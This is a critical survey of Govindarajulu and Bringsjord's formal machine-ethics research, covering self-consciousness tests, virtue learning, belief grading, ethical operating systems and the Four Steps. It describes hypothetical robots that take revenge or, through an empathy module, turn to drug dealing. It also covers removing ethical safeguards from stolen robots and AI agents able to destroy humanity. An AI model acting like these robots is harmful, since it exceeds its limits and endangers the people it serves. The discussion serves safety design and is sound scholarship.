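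In an example from Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and their co-authors, a robot named Robert, originally built for rescue work, takes revenge though nobody programmed it to. Its makers had installed a self-defense module that was harmless by itself, and its handlers later added a module for managing detainees, which had also passed inspection. The two modules together led to the revenge. The researchers conclude that testing modules separately is not enough, and that ethical control belongs in the robot's substrate, a layer like an operating system that nobody can remove or modify.

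They allowed the modules themselves to be neural networks, since first-order logic can in principle describe any computation. But D2 and D7 depend on what the network desires, which a logical description of its arithmetic doesn't reveal.

### The dumbing pill

Robert reasons about what it itself ought to do. In the 2015 conference paper *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, including Govindarajulu, require a morally competent robot to pass a test of self-consciousness. A robot that discusses blame, for instance, must be able to make claims like "I am not to blame."

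Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had already built a robot called Cogito to pass the mirror test, in which the subject must use a mirror to discover a mark on its own head. Cogito waves left and then right, and sees another agent do the same both times. It has one axiom that an agent that copies it twice in this way is its reflection, and another that if its reflection has a red splotch on its head, so does Cogito. Cogito doesn't want a splotch and knows that wiping its forehead will remove one, so it forms the intention to wipe.

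In 2005 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a harder test, based on an old puzzle about wise men. Three robots each take one of five pills. Three of the pills are placebos, and the other two, called "dumbing" pills, make a robot unable to speak. Two robots get the dumbing pills and the third gets a placebo. A tester asks each robot which pill it received, and an answer counts only if it comes with a proof.

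The Rensselaer team ran the test on three Naos, with taps on the head in place of pills. The robots knew the rules, but they did not know that the team had muted two of them. When the tester asked, "Which pill did you receive?", each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill. All three failed and tried to say "I don't know," but only one made a sound. It heard itself, added this to its knowledge, tried the proof again, and said, "Sorry, I know now!" The proof has three main steps:

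1. Everyone knows that a robot that takes a dumbing pill says nothing afterward.
2. The robot knows that it has just said "I don't know."
3. So the robot knows that it did not take a dumbing pill.

The last step is modus tollens, the rule for inferring "not *p*" from "if *p*, then not *q*" and "*q*". The robot could not take this step until it had spoken.

The logic is simple once the robot has line 2, but getting line 2 is harder because the robot must recognize the voice it hears as its own. In a simulated version of the test, the team's prover had no operator for perception, so they supplied line 2 as a ready-made *de se* formula. They also had to ask the question a second time to restart the prover. The physical robot did hear itself, but the paper doesn't describe how it could tell its own voice from another robot's. The formula the robot had to prove also refers to it by its label,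 R3, without the star that marks self-reference. Anyone who knew the rules and heard R3 speak could have worked out that R3 had not taken a dumbing pill.

Newspapers and broadcasters claimed much more. CNN's *July 2015* (2015) carried the subtitle "Human status, check!" and reported incorrectly that the robots were told they had received a dumbing pill. The Christian Science Monitor's headline was *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*. Researchers at Utrecht University called such claims "a gross exaggeration" in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015). They granted that the robots reasoned correctly and had a rudimentary form of self-observation, since the robots had to remember what they had said. They wrote that self-observation is probably necessary for self-consciousness but not enough for it.

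Bringsjord also denies that the robots were self-conscious. In a disclaimer in the paper, which he presents as his view alone, he says that self-consciousness requires subjective experience and that a mere machine cannot have any. He calls the robots "zombies" that engineers can build to pass tests. He adds that some of his co-authors may disagree, so the disclaimer is not evidence of what Govindarajulu thinks.

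### Nuclear deterrence

A threat deters a government only if the government believes that the other side will carry it out. The side making the threat must therefore reason about its opponent's beliefs, including the opponent's beliefs about its own beliefs. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Nuclear deterrence and the logic of deliberative mindreading* that such reasoning can quickly involve at least fifth-order beliefs, which have five nested "believes that" operators. Earlier work on how children predict where someone will look for an object needed only two nested operators. They modeled an interaction among idealized representatives of the United States, Israel, Iran and Russia in four increasingly detailed ways, the first two of which included no reasoning about beliefs. They then proved that, under certain suppositions, severe American economic sanctions would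 not deter Iran from working toward a massive first-strike capability against Israel. In one scenario deterrence fails whatever the United States does, because Iran has irrational beliefs. The proof shows which suppositions the prediction depends on, but it cannot show that the real governments satisfy them.

### Learning virtue by admiration

In all this work, engineers write the machine's duties by hand. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* and its successor, *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018), explore whether a machine could instead acquire good habits by watching others. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Rikhiya Ghosh wrote both papers, and the second was published in 2019.

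According to virtue ethics, the best action in a situation is the one a virtuous person would perform. Govindarajulu and his co-authors wanted to show that one could formalize this theory, as others had formalized theories based on rules or consequences. They do not claim that it is the right ethical theory for machines. They also thought virtuous robots might be easier to live with, because if virtues are stable and make behavior predictable, people could understand a robot by knowing its character.

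Govindarajulu and his colleagues first considered an account by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who defines virtue as loving good states of affairs or hating bad ones, then counts virtue itself as a good state of affairs. They objected that someone would have to show how this differs from consequentialism, and they did not see how to automate it. Instead they chose Linda Zagzebski's exemplarist virtue theory. She starts from the idea that a person can use the word "water" correctly without knowing a definition, as long as they know which stuff it refers to. In her view, people similarly learn what "honesty" means by pointing to honest people. They find these exemplars through the emotion of admiration, then study them to learn their traits.

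The 2019 version turns this into six definitions. A trait τ is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩, meaning that the agent does α in situations of type σ. The function ν gives an action's total utility, and Θ means that the agent is pleased, a notion the paper does not define.

| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Admiration | *a* is pleased, and believes that someone else, *b*, did α and that this was good overall | holds(admires(*a*, *b*, α), *t*) ↔ Θ(*a*, *t′*) ∧ **B**(*a*, *t*, *a* ≠ *b* ∧ *t′* < *t* ∧ happens(action(*b*, α), *t′*) ∧ ν(action(*b*, α), *t*) > 0) |
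| Exemplar | *l* has admired *e* at least *n* times | Exemplar(*e*, *l*) ↔ ∃!ⁿ*t* ∃α holds(admires(*l*, *e*, α), *t*) |
| Trait | *a* has done instances of α in at least *m* situations, which generalize to σ | From σᵢ and happens(action(αᵢ, *a*), *t*ᵢ) for each *i*, with *g*(σᵢ) = σ and *g*(αᵢ) = α, infer **Trait**(τ, *a*) |
| Learning a trait | *l* believes that one of its exemplars has τ | LearnTrait(*l*, τ, *t*) ↔ ∃*e* [Exemplar(*e*, *l*) ∧ **B**(*l*, *t*, **Trait**(τ, *e*))] |
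| Virtuous person | At least *n* agents regard *s* as an exemplar | **V**ₙ(*s*) ↔ ∃≥ⁿ*a* Exemplar(*s*, *a*) |
| Virtue | At least *n* virtuous agents have τ | **G**ₙ(τ) ↔ ∃≥ⁿ*a* **Trait**(τ, *a*) |

The prose definition of a virtue requires the agents who have the trait to be virtuous, but the formula omits this requirement. As printed, it makes lying a virtue if *n* agents lie habitually. Requiring **V** of each agent would fix the omission, but the definition would still be too broad. It would count going to bed early as a virtue if enough virtuous people did it, because the definitions don't separate the traits for which people admire an exemplar from the exemplar's other traits.

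A deeper problem is that whether an agent is virtuous depends only on how many agents admire it. The admirers need not be virtuous or well informed, so a swindler who convinces *n* people that he does good works counts as virtuous. In Zagzebski's theory, people keep studying their exemplars and can change their minds about them. The formal version cannot express this because Exemplar(*e*, *l*) has no time argument. The symbol ∃!ⁿ in its definition is also probably a mistake, since it normally means "exactly *n*", and someone admired more than *n* times would then no longer be an exemplar.

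The utility function ν uses the same sum as condition F2 of the double-effect paper, so preventing a death again adds nothing to an action's utility. Someone who dies saving two strangers has performed an action with negative utility, and no agent with accurate beliefs will admire it. An engineer could avoid this by adding a good fluent such as "safe", which the rescue starts. Without such a fluent, the definition excludes many of the heroes Zagzebski counts as exemplars. The earlier version also required that the admired action have no bad effects.

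### From two honest answers to honesty

To learn a trait, the machine must get from particular actions to a general habit. Govindarajulu and colleagues define a generalization of a set of formulas as another set from which one can derive them all. One way to find it is anti-unification, which compares expressions and puts a variable wherever they differ. From hungry(jack) and hungry(jill) it produces hungry(*x*). A higher-order version can replace predicates as well, so likes(jill, jack) and loves(jill, jim) become *P*(jill, *x*). In their example of honesty, the machine observes two patterns:

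- talkingWith(jack) → Honesty
- talkingWith(jill) → Honesty

It generalizes them to ∀*x* (talkingWith(*x*) → Honesty), or "be honest with everyone you talk to."

Two conversations are weak evidence for a rule this broad. The rule applies even when a murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and the method cannot learn the exception because it generalizes only from cases in which the exemplar was honest. An exemplar who told the truth twice and lied a hundred times would still have honesty as a trait if *m* is 2. A requirement in the 2018 version was meant to prevent this. The agent had to choose the action in a large fraction of the situations where it had alternatives. The fraction was misprinted as much greater than 1, which is impossible, but the requirement was sensible, and the later paper dropped it.

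Once the machine has learned ⟨σ, α⟩, a further rule implies that it does α whenever σ holds. The rule doesn't imply that α is permissible or obligatory. If two learned traits, such as honesty and kindness, call for incompatible actions, the result is a contradiction. The philosopher Julia Annas, whom Govindarajulu and colleagues cite, describes learners who begin by following instructions and end by acting from their own understanding, whereas the formal learner doesn't progress beyond imitation.

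Govindarajulu and his co-authors doubted that deep learning would suit this task, because people learn virtues from a few cases or from instruction, while the successful methods of the time needed many examples. That contrast is weaker now that language models can learn a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. Anti-unification still has the advantage that it produces an explicit rule a person can inspect.

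They tested the theory in a small simulated marketplace, using a version of ShadowProver extended with the new definitions. Seller *a* has a new item and an old one, and describes both accurately when asked. Agent *d* watches, learns a trait, and then correctly describes a third item. The prover took 3.6 seconds. In the 2018 paper, a similar example with broken and unbroken goods was worked out only by hand.

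The simulation left out the distinctive part of Zagzebski's theory, in which an agent admires someone and decides whom to imitate. Its input already stated that *d* considers *a* an exemplar and specified *d*'s beliefs about *a*'s state of mind. The run shows that the prover can generalize from two observations and apply the result when there are no competing exemplars or dishonest sellers.

The trait that *d* learned is also odd:

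⟨**B**(*d*, *t*, holds(*x*, *t*) ∧ ν(utter(*x*), *t*) > 0), utter(*x*)⟩

In English, if *d* believes that *x* is true and that saying so does more good than harm, it says *x*. The authors call this "a form of honesty", but it does not require *d* to admit that an item is old when *d* thinks the admission would do more harm than good, whereas an honest seller is supposed to admit it anyway. They also object that Hurka's account might turn out to be consequentialism, but this objection applies at least as strongly to their own theory, in which both admiration and the learned trait depend on total utility.

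Govindarajulu and his co-authors call the formalization "embryonic". They concede that they have not explained where the utilities come from, that the model has no account of uncertainty, and that its notion of learning is abstract and may be inadequate for more complex traits. They also say the formalization needs realistic examples and case studies, and they had already called the lack of these a bottleneck in 2018.

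## Building ethics into the whole machine

Neither the virtue model nor the double-effect check accounts for uncertainty. A robot outside the laboratory would have to act on incomplete evidence and conflicting reports, and its ethical reasoning would have to control everything else it does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord worked on both problems.

### Degrees of belief

In *Strength Factors* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord adapted a scale of belief from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. They wanted machines that could explain their uncertainty to ordinary users, who often misunderstand raw probabilities.

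| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Withholding judgment on φ is not more reasonable than believing φ |
| 2 | Some presumption in favor | Believing φ is more reasonable than believing ¬φ |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing φ is more reasonable than withholding judgment |
| 4 | Evident | φ is at level 3, and only certainties are more reasonable to believe |
| 5 | Certain | φ is at level 3, and nothing is more reasonable to believe |

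Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare the probabilities of the two statements if both have one. Otherwise, they compare how easily the agent can prove each statement. If it can't prove both, they compare how much it would have to change its knowledge to prove each one. Suppose a detective knows that either Alice or Bob committed a murder, that the murderer owned a certain gun at the time, and that Alice owned it earlier. The detective can prove that Alice did it by assuming only that she kept the gun, but proving that Bob did it requires a more complicated assumption, such as a sale. There is therefore some presumption that Alice is guilty.

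A conclusion has the strength of its weakest premise, and by default an agent can combine premises only if they are at most two levels apart. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use this limit to resolve the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a trillion tickets, an agent is certain that some ticket will win. For each ticket, the agent also believes at level 2 that the ticket will lose, so it believes at level 2 that no ticket will win. These two beliefs contradict each other, but they are three levels apart, so the agent cannot combine them to prove everything.

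This solution fails by the system's own rules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also prove that an agent who holds a belief at one level holds it at every lower level. The agent therefore believes at level 2 both that some ticket will win and that none will, and it can combine those beliefs. The underlying problem is the weakest-premise rule, under which a trillion small doubts weaken a conclusion no more than one does.

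### Four reports on a hospital

In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) extended the scale to an agent that receives conflicting reports from others. In their example, a NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians, but civilians may be inside the building. An adjudicator agent must decide whether double effect permits the squad to destroy it.

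Bringsjord and colleagues consider only the condition that the net good exceed a threshold, which requires that there be attackers inside and no civilians. They leave aside whether the harm is a means to the good, which is a hard question here because the strike would apparently prevent the attack by killing the attackers.

The adjudicator grades a claim by what the other agents believe. It holds the claim at level 1 if at least one agent believes it, at level 2 if more agents believe it than believe the opposite, at level 3 if more agents also believe it than withhold judgment, and at level 4 if all of them believe it. The table shows the adjudicator's grade after each report for the claim that the strike would not do enough good.

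| Source | Report | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside | 3 |
| Low-altitude drone with a bug | Someone is both inside and not inside | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar | Two people are inside, apparently assembling a weapon | 1 |
| Low-altitude drone after a repair | The two are civilians, and the weapon is a car engine | 3 |

The adjudicator treats the contradictory report as a withheld judgment, so the contradiction does not disrupt its reasoning. The repaired drone's report then replaces the contradictory one, and the adjudicator concludes that the strike is impermissible. ShadowProver took between 2.9 and 3.8 seconds to reason about each report.

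These grades do not follow from the definitions in the article, which list levels 2 and 3 in the reverse of their 2017 order. With the article's order, the second grade would be 1. The formal definition of "more reasonable" also doesn't count agents, so a single believer can match any number of opponents. Using the 2017 order and counting the agents reproduces every grade.

Counting reports is a poor way to decide whether to bomb a building. Both later reports show that the high-altitude drone was wrong that nobody was inside, but the adjudicator still counts its report against the strike. Without that mistaken report, the radar and the repaired drone would be tied. The article also never specifies what grade of evidence the squad needs before it may act, although the evidence for and against the strike is equally strong after the third report.

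Bringsjord and colleagues anticipated an objection from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem shows that, under a few reasonable conditions, no method can combine individual preferences into a group preference without making one individual a dictator. They replied that, instead of preferences, their agents send claims backed by arguments, and that the adjudicator, a kind of "philosopher king", weighs those arguments. In the hospital example, however, the quality of an agent's argument does not affect the grade.

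### An ethical operating system

An adjudicator is of little use if the rest of the machine can bypass it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, open with a parable set in 2084. A healthcare company finds that its robots' lack of empathy is shortening the lives of terminally ill patients and hurting profits. It buys an empathy module called COLT and quickly approves it as harmless. One robot is caring for a dying man whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. Among his belongings it finds a television drama about a chemistry teacher with cancer who makes methamphetamine to support his family. COLT evaluates this as the right course and instructs the robot to do the same.

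Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare two designs. In "Future 1", the operating system has a few rules against obvious harms, such as firing a gun at someone, and checks each module separately. In "Future 2", an "ethical substrate" sits between all the higher-level software and the sensors and motors. It must approve every action, and ideally every change to the modules.

Each module *M*, however it works inside, comes with lists of what it considers obligatory, optional and forbidden, and with a knowledge base. If *D*(*M*) stands for all of this, *D*(*R*) for the robot's own lists, *KB* for the robot's knowledge and ⊥ for a contradiction, the two checks are:

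- Future 1, for each module *M* separately: *KB* ∪ *D*(*M*) ⊢ ⊥?
- Future 2, for all modules together: *KB* ∪ *D*(*R*) ∪ *D*(*M*) ∪ *D*(*N*) ∪ … ⊢ ⊥?

In their worked example, COLT obliges the robot to take care of a patient's needs. According to another module, the patient needs money and the robot has no legal way to get any. The robot knows it would therefore have to sell drugs, which is illegal, and its designers have forbidden illegal acts. Each module passes the Future 1 check, but a theorem prover finds the contradiction during the Future 2 check.

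The example makes Future 1 look worse than it is. The robot's background knowledge already includes the statement that it takes care of the patient's needs, so the path to drug dealing doesn't depend on COLT. Future 1's check fails to catch the problem because it leaves out the designers' ban on illegal acts, which an engineer could add without changing the operating system. The robot that took revenge on its prisoner shows that the general danger is still real.

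The stronger argument for Future 2 is that people can remove safeguards that sit above the operating system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare such safeguards to the speed limiters in cars, which many owners can disable without making the car harder to drive. Terrorists who stole a military robot could similarly remove its ethical safeguards and still have a working weapon. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that this would be impossible in Future 2, but that is too strong, since a thief with the hardware might install another operating system. An ethical substrate is harder to remove only to the extent that the robot won't run without it.

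The Future 2 check also accepts any set of modules in which it finds no contradiction. DCEC is undecidable, so a module may pass only because the prover ran out of time. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues more broadly that no algorithm can infallibly, completely and tractably certify a general AI as safe. A substrate could avoid some of the difficulty by rejecting every module it could not prove safe, but it would then reject many safe ones. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not propose this.

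In 2015 they had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. The system they were developing with Scheutz's group used ethical reasoning only when a situation seemed ethically charged, so it did not meet their own requirement. They later wrote a 2018 chapter with three colleagues, "Ethical Operating Systems", which Bringsjord and colleagues say was the first to present the Four Steps. In 2021 the operating-system step was still incomplete for the hospital example, though they said finishing it would require no new research.

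An ethical operating system governs only one machine. In *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* (2018), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues proposed agents that recruit other agents over a network. For example, if the dog has damaged a household AI's robot, the AI might ask a person to move a cup, or it might send a toy blimp. Such an agent would have to give a formally verified justification for its solution and, where appropriate, for the claim that the solution is ethical.

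### The Four Steps

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu combine these ideas in their part of the 2023 position paper by Nallur and colleagues. They start from the "PAID problem", the claim that any powerful, autonomous and intelligent artificial agent is dangerous. Taken literally, this includes ethical machines, so their solution needs an exception the claim does not contain. They also concede that nobody can be sure which machines are autonomous until someone formalizes autonomy, and that this "borders on self-incrimination", since their own claim uses the word.

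Their solution has four steps:

1. Choose an ethical theory, and under it a code for the domain, such as the Nuremberg Code for medical experiments.
2. Automate reasoning with the theory, using ShadowProver and related programs.
3. Build this reasoning into the operating system, so that all the agent's code must comply with it.
4. Install the result in an agent.

Every action of the finished machine is the conclusion of a proof or argument. A checker can verify the reasoning by matching each step against an inference schema.

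In their example, a company called trAIn runs freight yards with autonomous robots and chooses double effect as the robots' ethical principle. A robot sees a runaway train heading for five other robots and flips a switch to divert it, so that it destroys only one. Double effect permits this action but does not require it, so the robot also needs a duty or goal that makes it act. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu see no reason, apart from money and talent, why governments should not require AI companies that transport goods and people to use such systems.

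They also state a "theorem" that artificial moral agents already exist on Earth. It depends on three definitions:

- An artificial agent is anything that maps what it perceives to actions.
- Any such agent that is capable of the Four Steps is a moral agent.
- Free will, following the AI pioneer John McCarthy, depends on what a system could do in its circumstances, even if its program determines what it will do.

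The first definition is so broad that it covers a program that computes factorials, as Bringsjord and colleagues had noted in 2018. The second matters more, because it makes the existence of moral agents depend on whether anyone has carried out the Four Steps. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu cite their 2017 work on double effect as evidence that someone has. But that work was a simulation with no ethical operating system, so it does not show that anyone has completed Step 3.

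Louise Dennis and Vivek Nallur, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, accept that the theorem follows from the definitions and from the nature of the work, but they doubt that the definitions capture what most writers mean by a moral agent. Many philosophers think a moral agent must have subjective experience and a stronger kind of free will. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu agree that machines can have neither, so Govindarajulu shares a view that Bringsjord stated for himself alone in 2015. They reply that there can be another kind of moral agent, with a formally defined "cognitive consciousness". The disagreement is therefore largely about what "moral agent" means, and the theorem does not settle whether anyone should hold such a machine responsible.

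### Superintelligence and guardians

The danger that Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe doesn't presuppose superhuman AI. They also endorse a stronger version of the PAID claim, that agents of this kind are able to destroy all of humanity, and say that this doesn't presuppose it either. In their 2084 parable, nearly everyone considers it silly to expect the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Progress in AI since 2015 has made that dismissal look premature, but their argument about danger doesn't depend on it.

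Bringsjord and Govindarajulu say they have no serious misgivings about the Four Steps, but they worry that a more powerful or more intelligent unethical machine could destroy an ethical one or brush it aside. Ethical machines would therefore need superior power and intelligence to serve as "guardians" of humanity. They give no design for a guardian and leave the debate for another occasion. By their own PAID claim, a guardian would itself be dangerous, and a mistake in its ethical theory would be very hard to correct if no other machine could stop it. The 2023 paper appears to be Govindarajulu's latest published statement on ethical AI of this kind.

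### Choosing one theory

Nallur objects to Step 1. He argues that more than one ethical principle may apply to any real problem, and that there may never be a deterministic way to choose among them. For example, a care-home robot that lets relatives video call a patient has to decide whether to turn on its camera in the bedroom. The caregiver needs access, but the patient expects privacy. Reasoning from duties and reasoning from consequences may give different answers. Nallur would have the robot predict the results of its actions and use the principle that the people affected prefer in that kind of case. This helps when those people agree, but the patient and the caregiver may disagree about the camera.

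Bringsjord and Govindarajulu largely concede the objection. After formalizing the main ethical theories, they believe any two of them contradict each other. An engineer who simply loaded two such theories into DCEC could end up with a machine that can prove anything. They hope to base the guardians on a minimal selection of theories, and they are studying Nallur's work, but they admit their solution is not yet developed enough to recommend.

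### The dispute over machine learning

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also claim that it is "mathematically impossible" to automate ethics with machine learning alone. They argue that ethical principles are declarative statements, such as "premeditated murder is morally wrong", which statistical learning cannot express. Applying this principle also requires facts about the case at hand, such as whether the killer planned the act, and no data about the past contain those facts. They add that a computer cannot genuinely learn a principle like double effect.

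Current practice undermines the first two arguments. Developers now train language models on written principles, and the models can state a principle and apply it to a situation that a user describes, even if the facts of that situation were not in the training data. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could reply that these systems do not rely on machine learning alone, because people wrote the principles, but then their claim would rule out very little that anyone is trying to build. Training on principles still does not guarantee that a model will follow them, and a model that has behaved well in thousands of tests may break a principle in the next case.

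They make a stronger case when they say that nobody can call a learned system unfair without stating a definition of fairness. Researchers who check such systems do supply definitions. *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes ethical verification throughout an AI's development, describes a method by Priya and Rao that uses a logic of obligation and time. Priya and Rao tested the method on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

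AI systems that write machine-checked proofs are a different kind of counterexample. By 2026 language models were proving difficult mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. Learned systems can therefore carry out long deductions in a formal language, which weakens the contrast between learning and logic. They could also help with the Four Steps. A proof can be checked the same way whatever its source, so a model could search for proofs that ShadowProver is too slow to find. A model could also draft the formulas that engineers now write by hand.

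But the guarantee in such a system comes from the checker, so this is not ethics by machine learning alone. The checker cannot verify that the formulas describe the hospital or the patient correctly. Two of the double-effect conditions also require that no proof exist, and a model's failure to find a proof does not establish that there is none.

Dennis took a more flexible position in 2023. She thought some settings require rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision, as Bringsjord and Govindarajulu propose. In others, a module with transparent rules could supervise a learned system, and in still others, machine learning might be enough. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes supervising robots that handle objects by combining learned estimates of ethical risk with a symbolic check of the rules. According to the paper, purely formal methods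 offer strong guarantees but may scale poorly and make limited use of contextual data. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) calls it an open challenge to combine sophisticated ethical theories with adaptive learning in a single architecture.
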